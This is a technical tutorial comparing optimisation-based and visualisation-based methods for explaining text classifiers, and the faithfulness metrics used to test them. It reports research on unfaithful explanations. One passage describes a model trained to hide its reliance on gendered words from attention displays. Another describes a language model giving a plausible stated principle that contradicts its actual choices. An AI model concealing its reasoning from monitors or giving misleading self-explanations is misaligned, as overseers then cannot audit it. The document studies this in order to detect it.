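# Faithful explanations of text classifiers: optimisation-based and visualisation-based methods compared

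## What is a faithful explanation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and a moderation system labels comments as toxic or acceptable. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a network chose a label by looking at them. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a label by pointing to words in the text. Such an explanation is faithful if those words are the ones the model relied on.

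Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "A slow start but a gorgeous, moving film" and rates it positive with probability 0.90. Which of the eight words produced that probability?

### From words to a probability

Before the network processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (We treat each word of the review as one token and ignore the comma.) Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that the network learned in training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the model that set the pattern for many later classifiers. It has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and its smaller version passes the embeddings through twelve layers. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into every token's vector. By the last layer, the vector for "gorgeous" also carries information from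 "slow", "but" and "film". This mixing lets the classifier take account of context, but it also makes the contribution of a single word hard to isolate.

BERT is an encoder, meaning that it turns text into vectors and does not write text. To make a classifier of it, Devlin and colleagues put a special token in front of every input and treat that token's final vector as a summary of the passage. They then add one output layer, which multiplies the summary by a table of weights to give one score per class. A function called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

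p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With two classes, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 correspond to scores about 2.2 apart. For two classes, the new layer adds only 1,536 weights to a network of 110 million parameters. Training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, then adjusts the new layer and the old network together.

The other kind of classifier is a generative language model with a prompt. The model already predicts the next token of a text, so it needs only an instruction and no new layer. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) puts each passage in a template that opens with "Classify sentiment" and ends with "Sentiment:". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities of the label words serve as class probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes prompting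 as the most common way to use a pretrained model.

Prompted models differ from encoders in two ways that affect explanation. They process text from left to right, so the vector at "slow" contains nothing from the later word "gorgeous", whereas in BERT information flows both ways. The instruction is also part of the input and can bias the model towards one label even without a review, so Basu and Chakraborty also run the template with the text left blank and record the output.

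### Attributions and rationales

An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs. For the review, we would expect high scores on "gorgeous" and "moving", a score near zero on "a", and a negative score on "slow".

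A rationale is a subset of the words offered as the reason for the prediction, here perhaps "gorgeous" and "moving". Any attribution can be turned into a rationale by choosing how many top-scoring tokens to keep. Basu and Chakraborty keep the top fifth, which is one or two words in an eight-word text. Other methods select a subset directly, without computing scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, requires a rationale to be sufficient for the prediction but allows it to omit further evidence, so "gorgeous" alone might qualify.

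Attributions and rationales of this sort are local explanations, which explain a single prediction, whereas global explanations describe a model's behaviour over all its inputs. "Slow" has a negative score in this review, but it might well have a positive one in "a slow burn that pays off".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe the extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that repeated back the words readers said they would use to classify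 the text would convince them entirely, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

Suppose a toxicity classifier was trained on comments in which the word "Muslim" appeared mostly amid abuse, and it now flags every comment containing the word, including "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup". A faithful explanation highlights "Muslim". This correctly shows the classifier's mistake, though the explanation itself looks wrong to a moderator because the word isn't toxic.

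Suppose the same classifier flags "That Muslim councillor is a clueless idiot". Highlighting "clueless idiot" as the explanation would be false, because the classifier still flags the comment when "a good listener" replaces the insult, even though most readers would mark the same words. A moderator who trusted that highlight would not expect the classifier to flag the comment about the neighbours and their soup.

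Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this last point into the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They study a related kind of explanation, the reasons that language models write for their own answers. Across 18 models, these reasons helped other models predict the answers to similar questions, but between 5 and 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so an observer who relied on this plausible principle would have predicted the wrong answer.

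Highlights can fail in the same way, and someone can make them fail on purpose. People commonly display a model's attention to each word as an explanation of its predictions. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to put almost no attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them for its predictions. Anyone checking the attention display for gender bias would have missed the model's reliance on these words.

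Some classifiers are designed to guarantee faithfulness by having one component select words and another predict the label from those words alone, but their explanations can still be unfaithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of such a model classifying the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative labels. It has also learned, from human examples, to select the sort of words that people cite. It therefore infers a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor uses only the highlighted word, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label. This shows that "what the model relied on" has to cover the whole model and not just its last step. Jacovi and Goldberg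 also dislike the word "rationale" because it suggests a human-like intent behind the selection. It remains the usual term, and as defined above it implies no intent.

An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, worse than an obviously bad one.

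People therefore cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation. Lyu and colleagues point out that if a highlight falls on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great", either the classifier really does use the function words, perhaps because of some accident in its training data, or the explanation is wrong. Basu and Chakraborty report that for one film review, attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while a gradient method picked out "a" and "movie". They examined four cases like the second, and the function words never preserved the prediction better than random words did. The odd-looking highlights were therefore unfaithful in these cases, but it took an experiment on the model to show this.

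Testing whether users perform better with explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction. Instead, researchers mostly remove the highlighted words, or everything else, and measure how much the prediction changes.

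Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and loses something. A highlight loses the interactions between words, because it gives each word one score, as if the words contributed independently. In the example review, "but" has no sentiment of its own. It discounts "a slow start" in favour of what follows, and no single score for "but" fully captures this. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect a determined critic to find a counterexample to any method, and they call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems right, and it makes it more useful to ask which texts a method is faithful enough for than to ask which method is faithful.

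### Two families of methods

A visualisation-based method derives a score for each token from the trained network and displays the scores as darker or lighter highlighting. For the example review, it produces eight scores. The scores may come from attention weights (how much one token's vector draws on another's), gradients (how fast the class score changes as a token's embedding changes), relevance (a share of the output that the method passes back through the layers to the input), or activations (the values inside the network as it runs).

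An optimisation-based method begins with a stated problem and offers the solution as the explanation. For the review the problem might be:

minimise the number of words in S, subject to p(positive | only the words in S) ≥ 0.80

The chosen words might be "gorgeous" alone, or "gorgeous" and "moving". Solving the optimisation problem usually requires running the classifier many times on altered versions of the text, or training an extra component, but the user then knows exactly which property the chosen words are supposed to have.

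The division between optimisation-based and visualisation-based methods is a working one, not a standard taxonomy. Lyu and colleagues sort more than 110 methods into five categories, according to whether they compare examples, analyse the model's internal structures, propagate a signal backwards, intervene on the input or the model, or build the explanation into the model. Sarpong and Commey, whose survey also covers methods outside text, sort by mathematical form and get different groups. Here, a method is classified by where its scores come from, because almost any method's output can be displayed as highlighted text.

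Some methods are both optimisation-based and visualisation-based. LIME runs the classifier on many perturbed copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. The fitting is an optimisation, but the output is a score per word, which people nearly always view as a highlight. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are even harder to classify. One definition takes a word's average contribution over all the combinations of other words it could join, which involves no optimisation. Yet as Sarpong and Commey note, a suitably weighted linear regression yields the same numbers, and a regression is an optimisation problem. The select-then-predict models described above learn their selections by optimisation, but they are a type of classifier and cannot explain an existing one.

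The choice of method matters because methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If two methods claim to measure the same thing and their rankings conflict, at most one ranking can accurately describe what the model relied on. But in Sarpong and Commey's view, every attribution method depends on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent, and two methods may differ because they measure different things. Lyu and colleagues decline to name a most faithful family of methods because the methods within each family vary too much.

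### The recurring datasets

Five collections of labelled text turn up again and again in the experiments.

- SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, with about 67,000 in the training set.
- IMDB has the same two labels but uses whole film reviews, often a few hundred words long.
- e-SNLI is a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The texts are short, at 16 tokens on average.
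- AG News contains news items on four topics.
- HateXplain contains social media posts that annotators classed as hateful, offensive or normal.

HateXplain and e-SNLI also come with human rationales, the words annotators marked as reasons for the label. Researchers use these to measure plausibility. They commonly divide the number of words that both the method and the annotators chose by the number that either chose. If people mark "gorgeous" and "moving" in the example review and a method returns "gorgeous" and "film", the overlap is one word out of three. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between this overlap and faithfulness on e-SNLI.

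Human marks also depend on the annotation rules. DeYoung and colleagues report that e-SNLI's annotators had to mark at least one word of the premise for entailment, had to mark at least one word in each sentence for contradiction, and could mark only the hypothesis for neutral pairs. A method that highlights a premise word in a neutral pair therefore loses plausibility, even if the classifier relied on that word.

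## How is faithfulness measured?

Tests of faithfulness usually remove words from a text and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on "gorgeous" and "moving", its confidence should fall when those words are removed and stay high when only those words remain. DeYoung and colleagues based two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on these expectations, and both are now among the most widely used in the field.

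### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Write p(x) for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class on the full text x, and R for the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Both formulas use the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. For the example review, this is the probability of "positive", even if the classifier would label the shortened text negative.

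A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes what the classifier relied on. It should have low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale preserves the prediction. Despite the name, a high sufficiency score means the rationale is insufficient. Here are invented probabilities for two rationales of the example review, whose full text scores 0.90.

| Rationale | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
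|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous", "moving" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "a", "film" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Deleting "a" and "film" barely affects the prediction, and on their own these words leave the classifier close to undecided.

Either measure can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the classifier becomes more confident after the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident on the rationale alone than on the full text, which can happen when the rest of the text contains evidence against the label. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.079 for rationales from LIME.

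Size matters too. If the whole review counted as its own rationale, it would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and would explain nothing. Comparisons therefore make sense only between rationales of similar size, and an attribution needs a cut-off before anyone can test it this way. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off for each dataset at the average length of the human rationales. Any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, though, so they also average over five of them, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens:

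average comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without R_k)], for k = 0, 1, …, 5

R_k is the rationale at the k-th cut-off. R_0 is empty, so its term is zero, but it still counts in the divisor. Average sufficiency works the same way. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so rationales for a review of that length range from about 8 to 387 tokens. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five cut-offs but divides by five, so identical drops in probability give a comprehensiveness score one-fifth higher.

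Real scores tend to be less extreme than the invented ones. On the ERASER film reviews, LIME averaged 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while a random ordering of the tokens, used as a baseline, scored 0.058 and 0.330.

### The perturbation curve

DeYoung and colleagues call their averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve", an idea from image recognition. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which colour an image according to how much each region mattered. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixels, one square at a time, starting with the square that scored highest in the heatmap. After each step they recorded the classifier's score for the original class. The perturbation curve plots these scores against the number of steps.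 A good ranking puts the important squares first, so the curve falls steeply and leaves a large area above it.

The same procedure works on words. Suppose a method ranks the words of the review in the order "gorgeous", "moving", "film", "but", "a", "A", "start", "slow". The table shows invented probabilities as we delete words from the top of this ranking (most relevant first) and from the bottom (least relevant first).

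| Words deleted | Most relevant first | p(positive) | Least relevant first | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | gorgeous | 0.86 | slow | 0.94 |
| 2 | moving | 0.40 | start | 0.94 |
| 3 | film | 0.38 | A | 0.93 |
| 4 | but | 0.30 | a | 0.92 |
| 5 | a | 0.30 | but | 0.90 |
| 6 | A | 0.30 | film | 0.85 |
| 7 | start | 0.28 | moving | 0.82 |
| 8 | slow | 0.50 | gorgeous | 0.50 |

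The AOPC is the average drop from 0.90. Over all eight deletions, removing the most relevant words first gives an AOPC of about 0.49 (higher is better), and removing the least relevant first gives about 0.05 (lower is better).

Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first is closely related to sufficiency. After six deletions only "gorgeous" and "moving" remain, and the drop of 0.05 is the sufficiency of that rationale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first and sufficiency as the AOPC when the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first, with both averaged over every possible rationale size.

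Papers calculate AOPC in different ways. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mostly about the top of the ranking, and they counted the untouched image as a step. If we stop after two words and count the untouched review, the same ranking scores (0 + 0.04 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.18. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which proposes an activation-based method for text classifiers, defines AOPC as the average drop over all texts at a single cut-off. With a cut-off of two words, the review would contribute 0.50 to that average. The same explanation can therefore score 0.18, 0.49 or 0.50, so AOPC figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same conventions.

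A low rank can also mean different things under different methods. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), an early application of these tests to text, compared two ways of scoring words. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives negative scores to words that count against the class, and deleting its lowest-scoring words increased the classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient and ignores its sign. Its lowest scores were mostly zero, and deleting those words had even less effect than deleting words at random. We should expect both results. In the review, a signed method puts "slow" last, whereas a method that measures only the size of a word's effect might put "slow" near the top and "a" last. The signed method would then do better in both directions, because deleting "slow" early raises the probability.

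Other tests record only whether the label changes. Chan and colleagues describe one that removes tokens in order of importance and measures the fraction removed when the label flips. For the review, the label flips after two of the eight words are removed, so the fraction is 0.25. Such tests can contradict the probability-based ones. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of the same classifier for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked best by the fraction needed for a flip and worst by sufficiency.

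### Hiding part of each word

Deleting words outright creates two problems, which Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set out to reduce. It ignores the scores within a rationale. If one method gives "gorgeous" 0.9 and "moving" 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9, the top two words are the same and so are the results. Deletion also produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the texts the model was trained on. The classifier has probably never seen a review that reads "A slow start but a film", and its reaction may reflect the broken text as much as the missing words. (The choice of removal operator, such as deletion or a mask token, affects this too.)

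Their solution is to hide part of each token's embedding. Each token i has an embedding x_i and an attribution score a_i between 0 and 1. The altered embedding is

x_i′ = x_i ⊙ e_i

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and each entry of e_i is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. For soft sufficiency q = a_i, so important tokens stay mostly intact. For soft comprehensiveness q = 1 − a_i, so important tokens lose the most. In the smaller version of BERT an embedding has 768 numbers. If "gorgeous" has a score of 0.8, about 614 of its numbers survive in the sufficiency test and about 154 in the comprehensiveness test. For an "a" with a score of 0.05, the figures are about 38 and 730. No cut-off is necessary, because every token takes part.

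Zhao and Aletras also reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better, and rescale both measures against a blank input. If the blank input scores 0.50, the reversed sufficiency of "gorgeous, moving" is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.88, and that of "a, film" is about 0.13. The *EvalxNLP* toolkit (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses the soft variants in place of the hard ones because complete removal gives inaccurate measurements. However, it lists soft sufficiency as lower-is-better, so readers have to check the direction each time.

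Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and original measures by checking how often each rated a real explanation as more faithful than random scores, a property Chan and colleagues had named diagnosticity. Averaged over four datasets and five attribution methods, the soft versions raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. They did worse only for sufficiency on AG News and comprehensiveness on MultiRC.

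On these figures, soft comprehensiveness is barely better than chance (0.5), and soft sufficiency is worse. The hard measures also look surprisingly weak. With BERT on short film-review sentences, Chan and colleagues found that hard comprehensiveness gave the real explanation the better score 75% of the time, but Zhao and Aletras report only 41% for BERT on the same dataset. Zhao and Aletras tested different attribution methods and set negative drops to zero, which creates ties in which neither explanation wins. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

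Another weakness of the soft variants is that their formulas depend on the scale of the scores as well as their order. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would get a perfect mark on both tests, because the text would be left intact in the sufficiency test and blanked in the comprehensiveness test. The hard measures avoid this by fixing the size of the rationale. An evaluator who uses the soft ones needs an equivalent restriction, such as a fixed total for the scores. The soft variants also reduce the out-of-distribution problem at best, because an embedding with most of its numbers set to zero is not an ordinary input either.

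### Redundant evidence

In the table of deletions, removing "gorgeous" lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.86, because "moving" still supports the positive label. "Gorgeous" on its own gives a probability of 0.82. As a one-word rationale, it therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.04 and a sufficiency of 0.08, which makes it nearly as good as the pair "gorgeous, moving" by sufficiency but nearly as bad as "a, film" by comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the word is enough for the prediction and the classifier can also make the prediction without it.

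Redundancy is a particular problem for leave-one-out methods, which score each word by the effect of deleting it alone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, point out that if two parts of an input play the same critical role and the prediction needs only one, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. Suppose deleting "moving" alone also leaves 0.86. The review without either word gets 0.40. Whichever word is added back first raises this by 0.46, and the other raises it by 0.04. Each word's Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and the two values add up to the pair's comprehensiveness of 0.50.

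The problem also limits how well any explanation can score. Edin and colleagues consider a toy model with four inputs that are present or absent:

f = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

With everything present, f is 1. Deleting x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ still satisfies the first bracket. Even the best possible order of deletion reaches an AOPC of only 0.6. If each "or" becomes "and", the first deletion already costs 0.7, and the best order reaches 0.925. The reverse holds for sufficiency, where the best possible scores are 0.325 for "or" and 0.65 for "and". Low comprehensiveness may therefore come from a classifier with several sufficient reasons and not from a bad explanation. (Their normalised AOPC adjusts for this by placing each score between the worst and best possible for that model and text.)

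Retraining the classifier does not remove redundancy, and can make it worse. In the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test, researchers delete the top-ranked tokens throughout a dataset, train a new model on what remains and measure how far its accuracy falls. This makes the shortened texts familiar to the model, but Sarpong and Commey note that it requires a full retraining for every point measured. The new model can also learn to use words that the old one ignored. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) explains that accuracy may then stay high even though the explanation of the old model was faithful. A small fall is therefore inconclusive, although a large one is evidence of faithfulness. The paper's remedy is to recompute the scores after each round of deletion, so that a faithful method can find the substitute words and remove them next. Some redundancy may remain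 unless each round deletes just one token.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even between rationales of equal size. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example using a model with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score. When scores are rescaled so that the full input scores 1, the rationale made of features 2 and 3 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.65. Features 3 and 4 together have a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which is better because higher is better, but a sufficiency of 0.70, which is worse because lower is better. Features 1 and 2 cause the largest drops when deleted one at a time, yet as a pair they do worst on both measures.

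Something similar happens with real classifiers. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention scored better than a random ordering on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the metrics measure different quantities, not because they measure the same one badly. A reader can take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. Asking for a faithful explanation doesn't specify which reading is meant, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. A user who wants to know whether deleting an insult would get a comment past a toxicity filter needs the first reading, which comprehensiveness tests. An auditor who suspects that the word "Muslim" is enough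 to trigger the filter needs the second, which sufficiency tests.

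## How do visualisation-based methods choose which words to highlight?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are used to test finished explanations, and visualisation-based methods don't compute them when choosing which words to highlight. Most of these methods take values from the trained network after one or two passes through it and use them as a proxy for what a deletion experiment would show. How good the proxy is depends on what the values measure.

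### Attention weights and rollout

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which every layer updates a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from across the text. The weights in this average are the attention weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The layer computes a query vector and a key vector from each token's current vector. Q holds the queries, K holds the keys, and d is the length of a key. The entry in row i and column j of A is the share that token i takes from token j, so every row sums to 1. Each of the smaller BERT's twelve layers has twelve such tables, one per "head". To get one score per word, people often average the last layer's tables across heads and keep only the row for the special summary token.

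These scores show how much the summary vector draws on each position in one layer, but not how much it draws on each word, because by then the vector at "film" also carries information from "gorgeous". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each token's effect on the prediction, using a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and noted how much the probability of the correct class changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

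Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, so a token always keeps some of its own vector. Rollout represents this by mixing every attention table half and half with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

Â = ½A + ½I

rollout = Â_L × Â_(L−1) × … × Â_1

For example, suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, which are the summary token, "gorgeous" and "film". In the second layer, the summary token gives them weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so a display of that layer highlights "film". In the first layer, "film" gives a weight of 0.8 to "gorgeous" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout averages each layer's weights equally with the identity matrix I, so the summary token's weights in the second layer become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and those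 of "film" in the first become 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Rollout therefore gives "gorgeous" 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22 and "film" 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so it highlights "gorgeous" more strongly than "film".

On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word, reached 0.70. The gain was much smaller on sentiment. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for a small BERT-type classifier on SST-2, the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

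Rollout also leaves out much of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the missing parts: the transformations that a layer applies to vectors before and after averaging them, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward sublayers. In the paper's models, which predict age from medical measurements, the rows of the rollout matrix grew more alike with depth. If the same happens in a text classifier, the summary token's row will resemble every other row, and the highlight will mostly describe how the network mixes tokens in general. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to diagnose this mixing and decline to call it a faithful attribution.

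Another limit of attention for classification is that the tables are the same whichever class we ask about. Rollout has the same limit, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image models. Neither score shows whether "slow" counted for or against the positive label.

### Gradients and relevance

Gradients do depend on the class. Write f for the score of the predicted class and x_i for the embedding of token i. The gradient norm is

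s_i = ‖∂f/∂x_i‖

and measures how fast the score would change if the embedding moved a little in the most sensitive direction. Gradient times input is

s_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

and estimates how much of the score the word contributes, on the assumption that the network behaves like a linear function.

We can check both on a linear classifier. Let each word have an embedding x_i of two numbers, and let the positive score be the sum of w · x_i over all words plus a bias of 0.2, with w = (2, −1). The text is "slow gorgeous film".

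| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (−0.5, 0.6) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | −1.6 |
| gorgeous | (1.0, 0.2) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| film | (0.1, 0.1) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.1 |

The score is −1.6 + 1.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, where the final 0.2 is the bias and is not attributed to any word. Deleting "gorgeous" lowers the score by 1.8, so gradient times input is perfectly faithful here. The gradient norm is the same for all three words, so it cannot rank them, although it correctly shows that the classifier is equally sensitive to a small change in any of them.

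Real classifiers are not linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong where the score has levelled off. If "gorgeous" and "moving" each add 1 to a total, and the classifier caps its score at 1, then a text with both words has a total of 2. A small change in either word's contribution leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. Gradient times input therefore rates both words at zero, as leave-one-out does when evidence is redundant.

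Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input x:

s_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from zero to the full text and 0 along the second half, so each word gets 0.5. The two word scores add up to 1, the difference between the classifier's scores for the text and the baseline. Word scores add up to this difference for any network smooth enough to integrate. How integrated gradients divide the difference among the words depends on the baseline chosen to represent a blank text. An embedding of zeros is a common choice, but neither it nor most points on the path correspond to any word, so the method averages gradients over inputs that the classifier was not trained on.

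This may be one reason why gradient methods do less well on BERT than on older networks. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words from film-review sentences in order of importance until the label flipped. With a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, they had to delete less than a quarter of the words when ranking them by either gradient times input or integrated gradients. With BERT, they had to delete about half the words using integrated gradients and over 60% using gradient times input, but only about 30% using leave-one-out scores.

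Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In its simplest form, a unit i with value a_i and weight w_ij to unit j in the next layer receives the relevance

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj] × R_j

Every unit thus passes its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. This traces the score back to the inputs. For the linear classifier above, the result matches gradient times input, provided that the bias keeps its own 0.2. The simple rule does not cover two operations in transformers, attention, which multiplies two computed quantities, and normalisation, which divides by a third. Transformers therefore need extra rules, and different choices of rules produce different highlights.

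### Highlights from activations

*Contrast-CAT* applies the idea of gradient times input inside the network. It belongs to a line of methods that multiply each token's activations (the vector A_i at a given layer) by the gradient of the class score. Activations also contain a good deal that has nothing to do with the class, such as grammar and topic, and *Contrast-CAT* tries to subtract this with a reference text R that the classifier considers very unlikely to belong to the class:

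s_i = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ × [∂f/∂A_i^ℓ · (A_i^ℓ − R_i^ℓ)]

The sum runs over all layers ℓ, and α_i^ℓ is the average attention to token i. The procedure uses 30 references per class, each with a class score below 0.001, which gives 30 candidate maps. It then deletes the top words of each map one by one, discards every map whose average drop in probability is below the mean plus one standard deviation, and averages the remaining maps.

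The table gives results for BERT. The deletion score is the area under the AOPC curve for cut-offs from 10% to 90% of tokens, with the most relevant tokens deleted first (higher is better). The last column compares each method's ranking of the words for the predicted class with its ranking for another class. A value of 1 means that the highlights do not depend on the class.

| Method | Deletion, SST-2 | Deletion, IMDB | Correlation between classes, SST-2 |
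|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.386 | 0.335 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 0.339 | 1.00 |
| Relevance propagation, all layers | 0.310 | 0.233 | 0.71 |
| Relevance with attention gradients | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.34 |
| AttCAT (activations, no reference) | 0.461 | 0.644 | below 0.05 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.738 | below 0.05 |

Rollout does no better than plain last-layer attention, although it correlates more strongly with gradients. Relevance with attention gradients, AttCAT and Contrast-CAT use the gradient of the class score as well as attention, and they do better than both rollout and last-layer attention. However, adding the gradient does not guarantee a good score. Attention simply multiplied by its own gradient scored only 0.109 on SST-2 and 0.075 on IMDB.

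The choice of references clearly matters. When they came from the same class as the text, the SST-2 score fell to 0.089, and with random references it was 0.433, slightly below AttCAT's. Still, part of the lead over other methods probably comes from the filter, which keeps the maps that do best on a deletion test, the same kind of test the table reports. The filter also makes Contrast-CAT a borderline case, since it searches among candidates for a high score, as optimisation-based methods do.

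SIDU, short for Similarity Difference and Uniqueness, is another borderline case. It comes from image recognition, and Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024), in *SIDU-TXT*, transferred it to a convolutional text classifier, a network that slides 128 small filters along the text. Each filter responds to certain short sequences of words. Jahromi and colleagues turn each filter's responses into a mask that keeps the words where the response exceeds 0.5 and blanks the others. They run the classifier on every masked text and compare its prediction P_i with the original prediction P:

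SID_i = exp(−‖P − P_i‖ / 2σ²)

U_i = Σ_j ‖P_i − P_j‖

W_i = SID_i × U_i

SID is high when the mask preserves the prediction, and σ sets how quickly SID falls. U is high when the other masks lead to different predictions. A mask therefore gets a large weight W if it keeps words that are enough for the label and that most masks miss. The final heatmap averages the ten masks with the largest weights, each multiplied by its weight.

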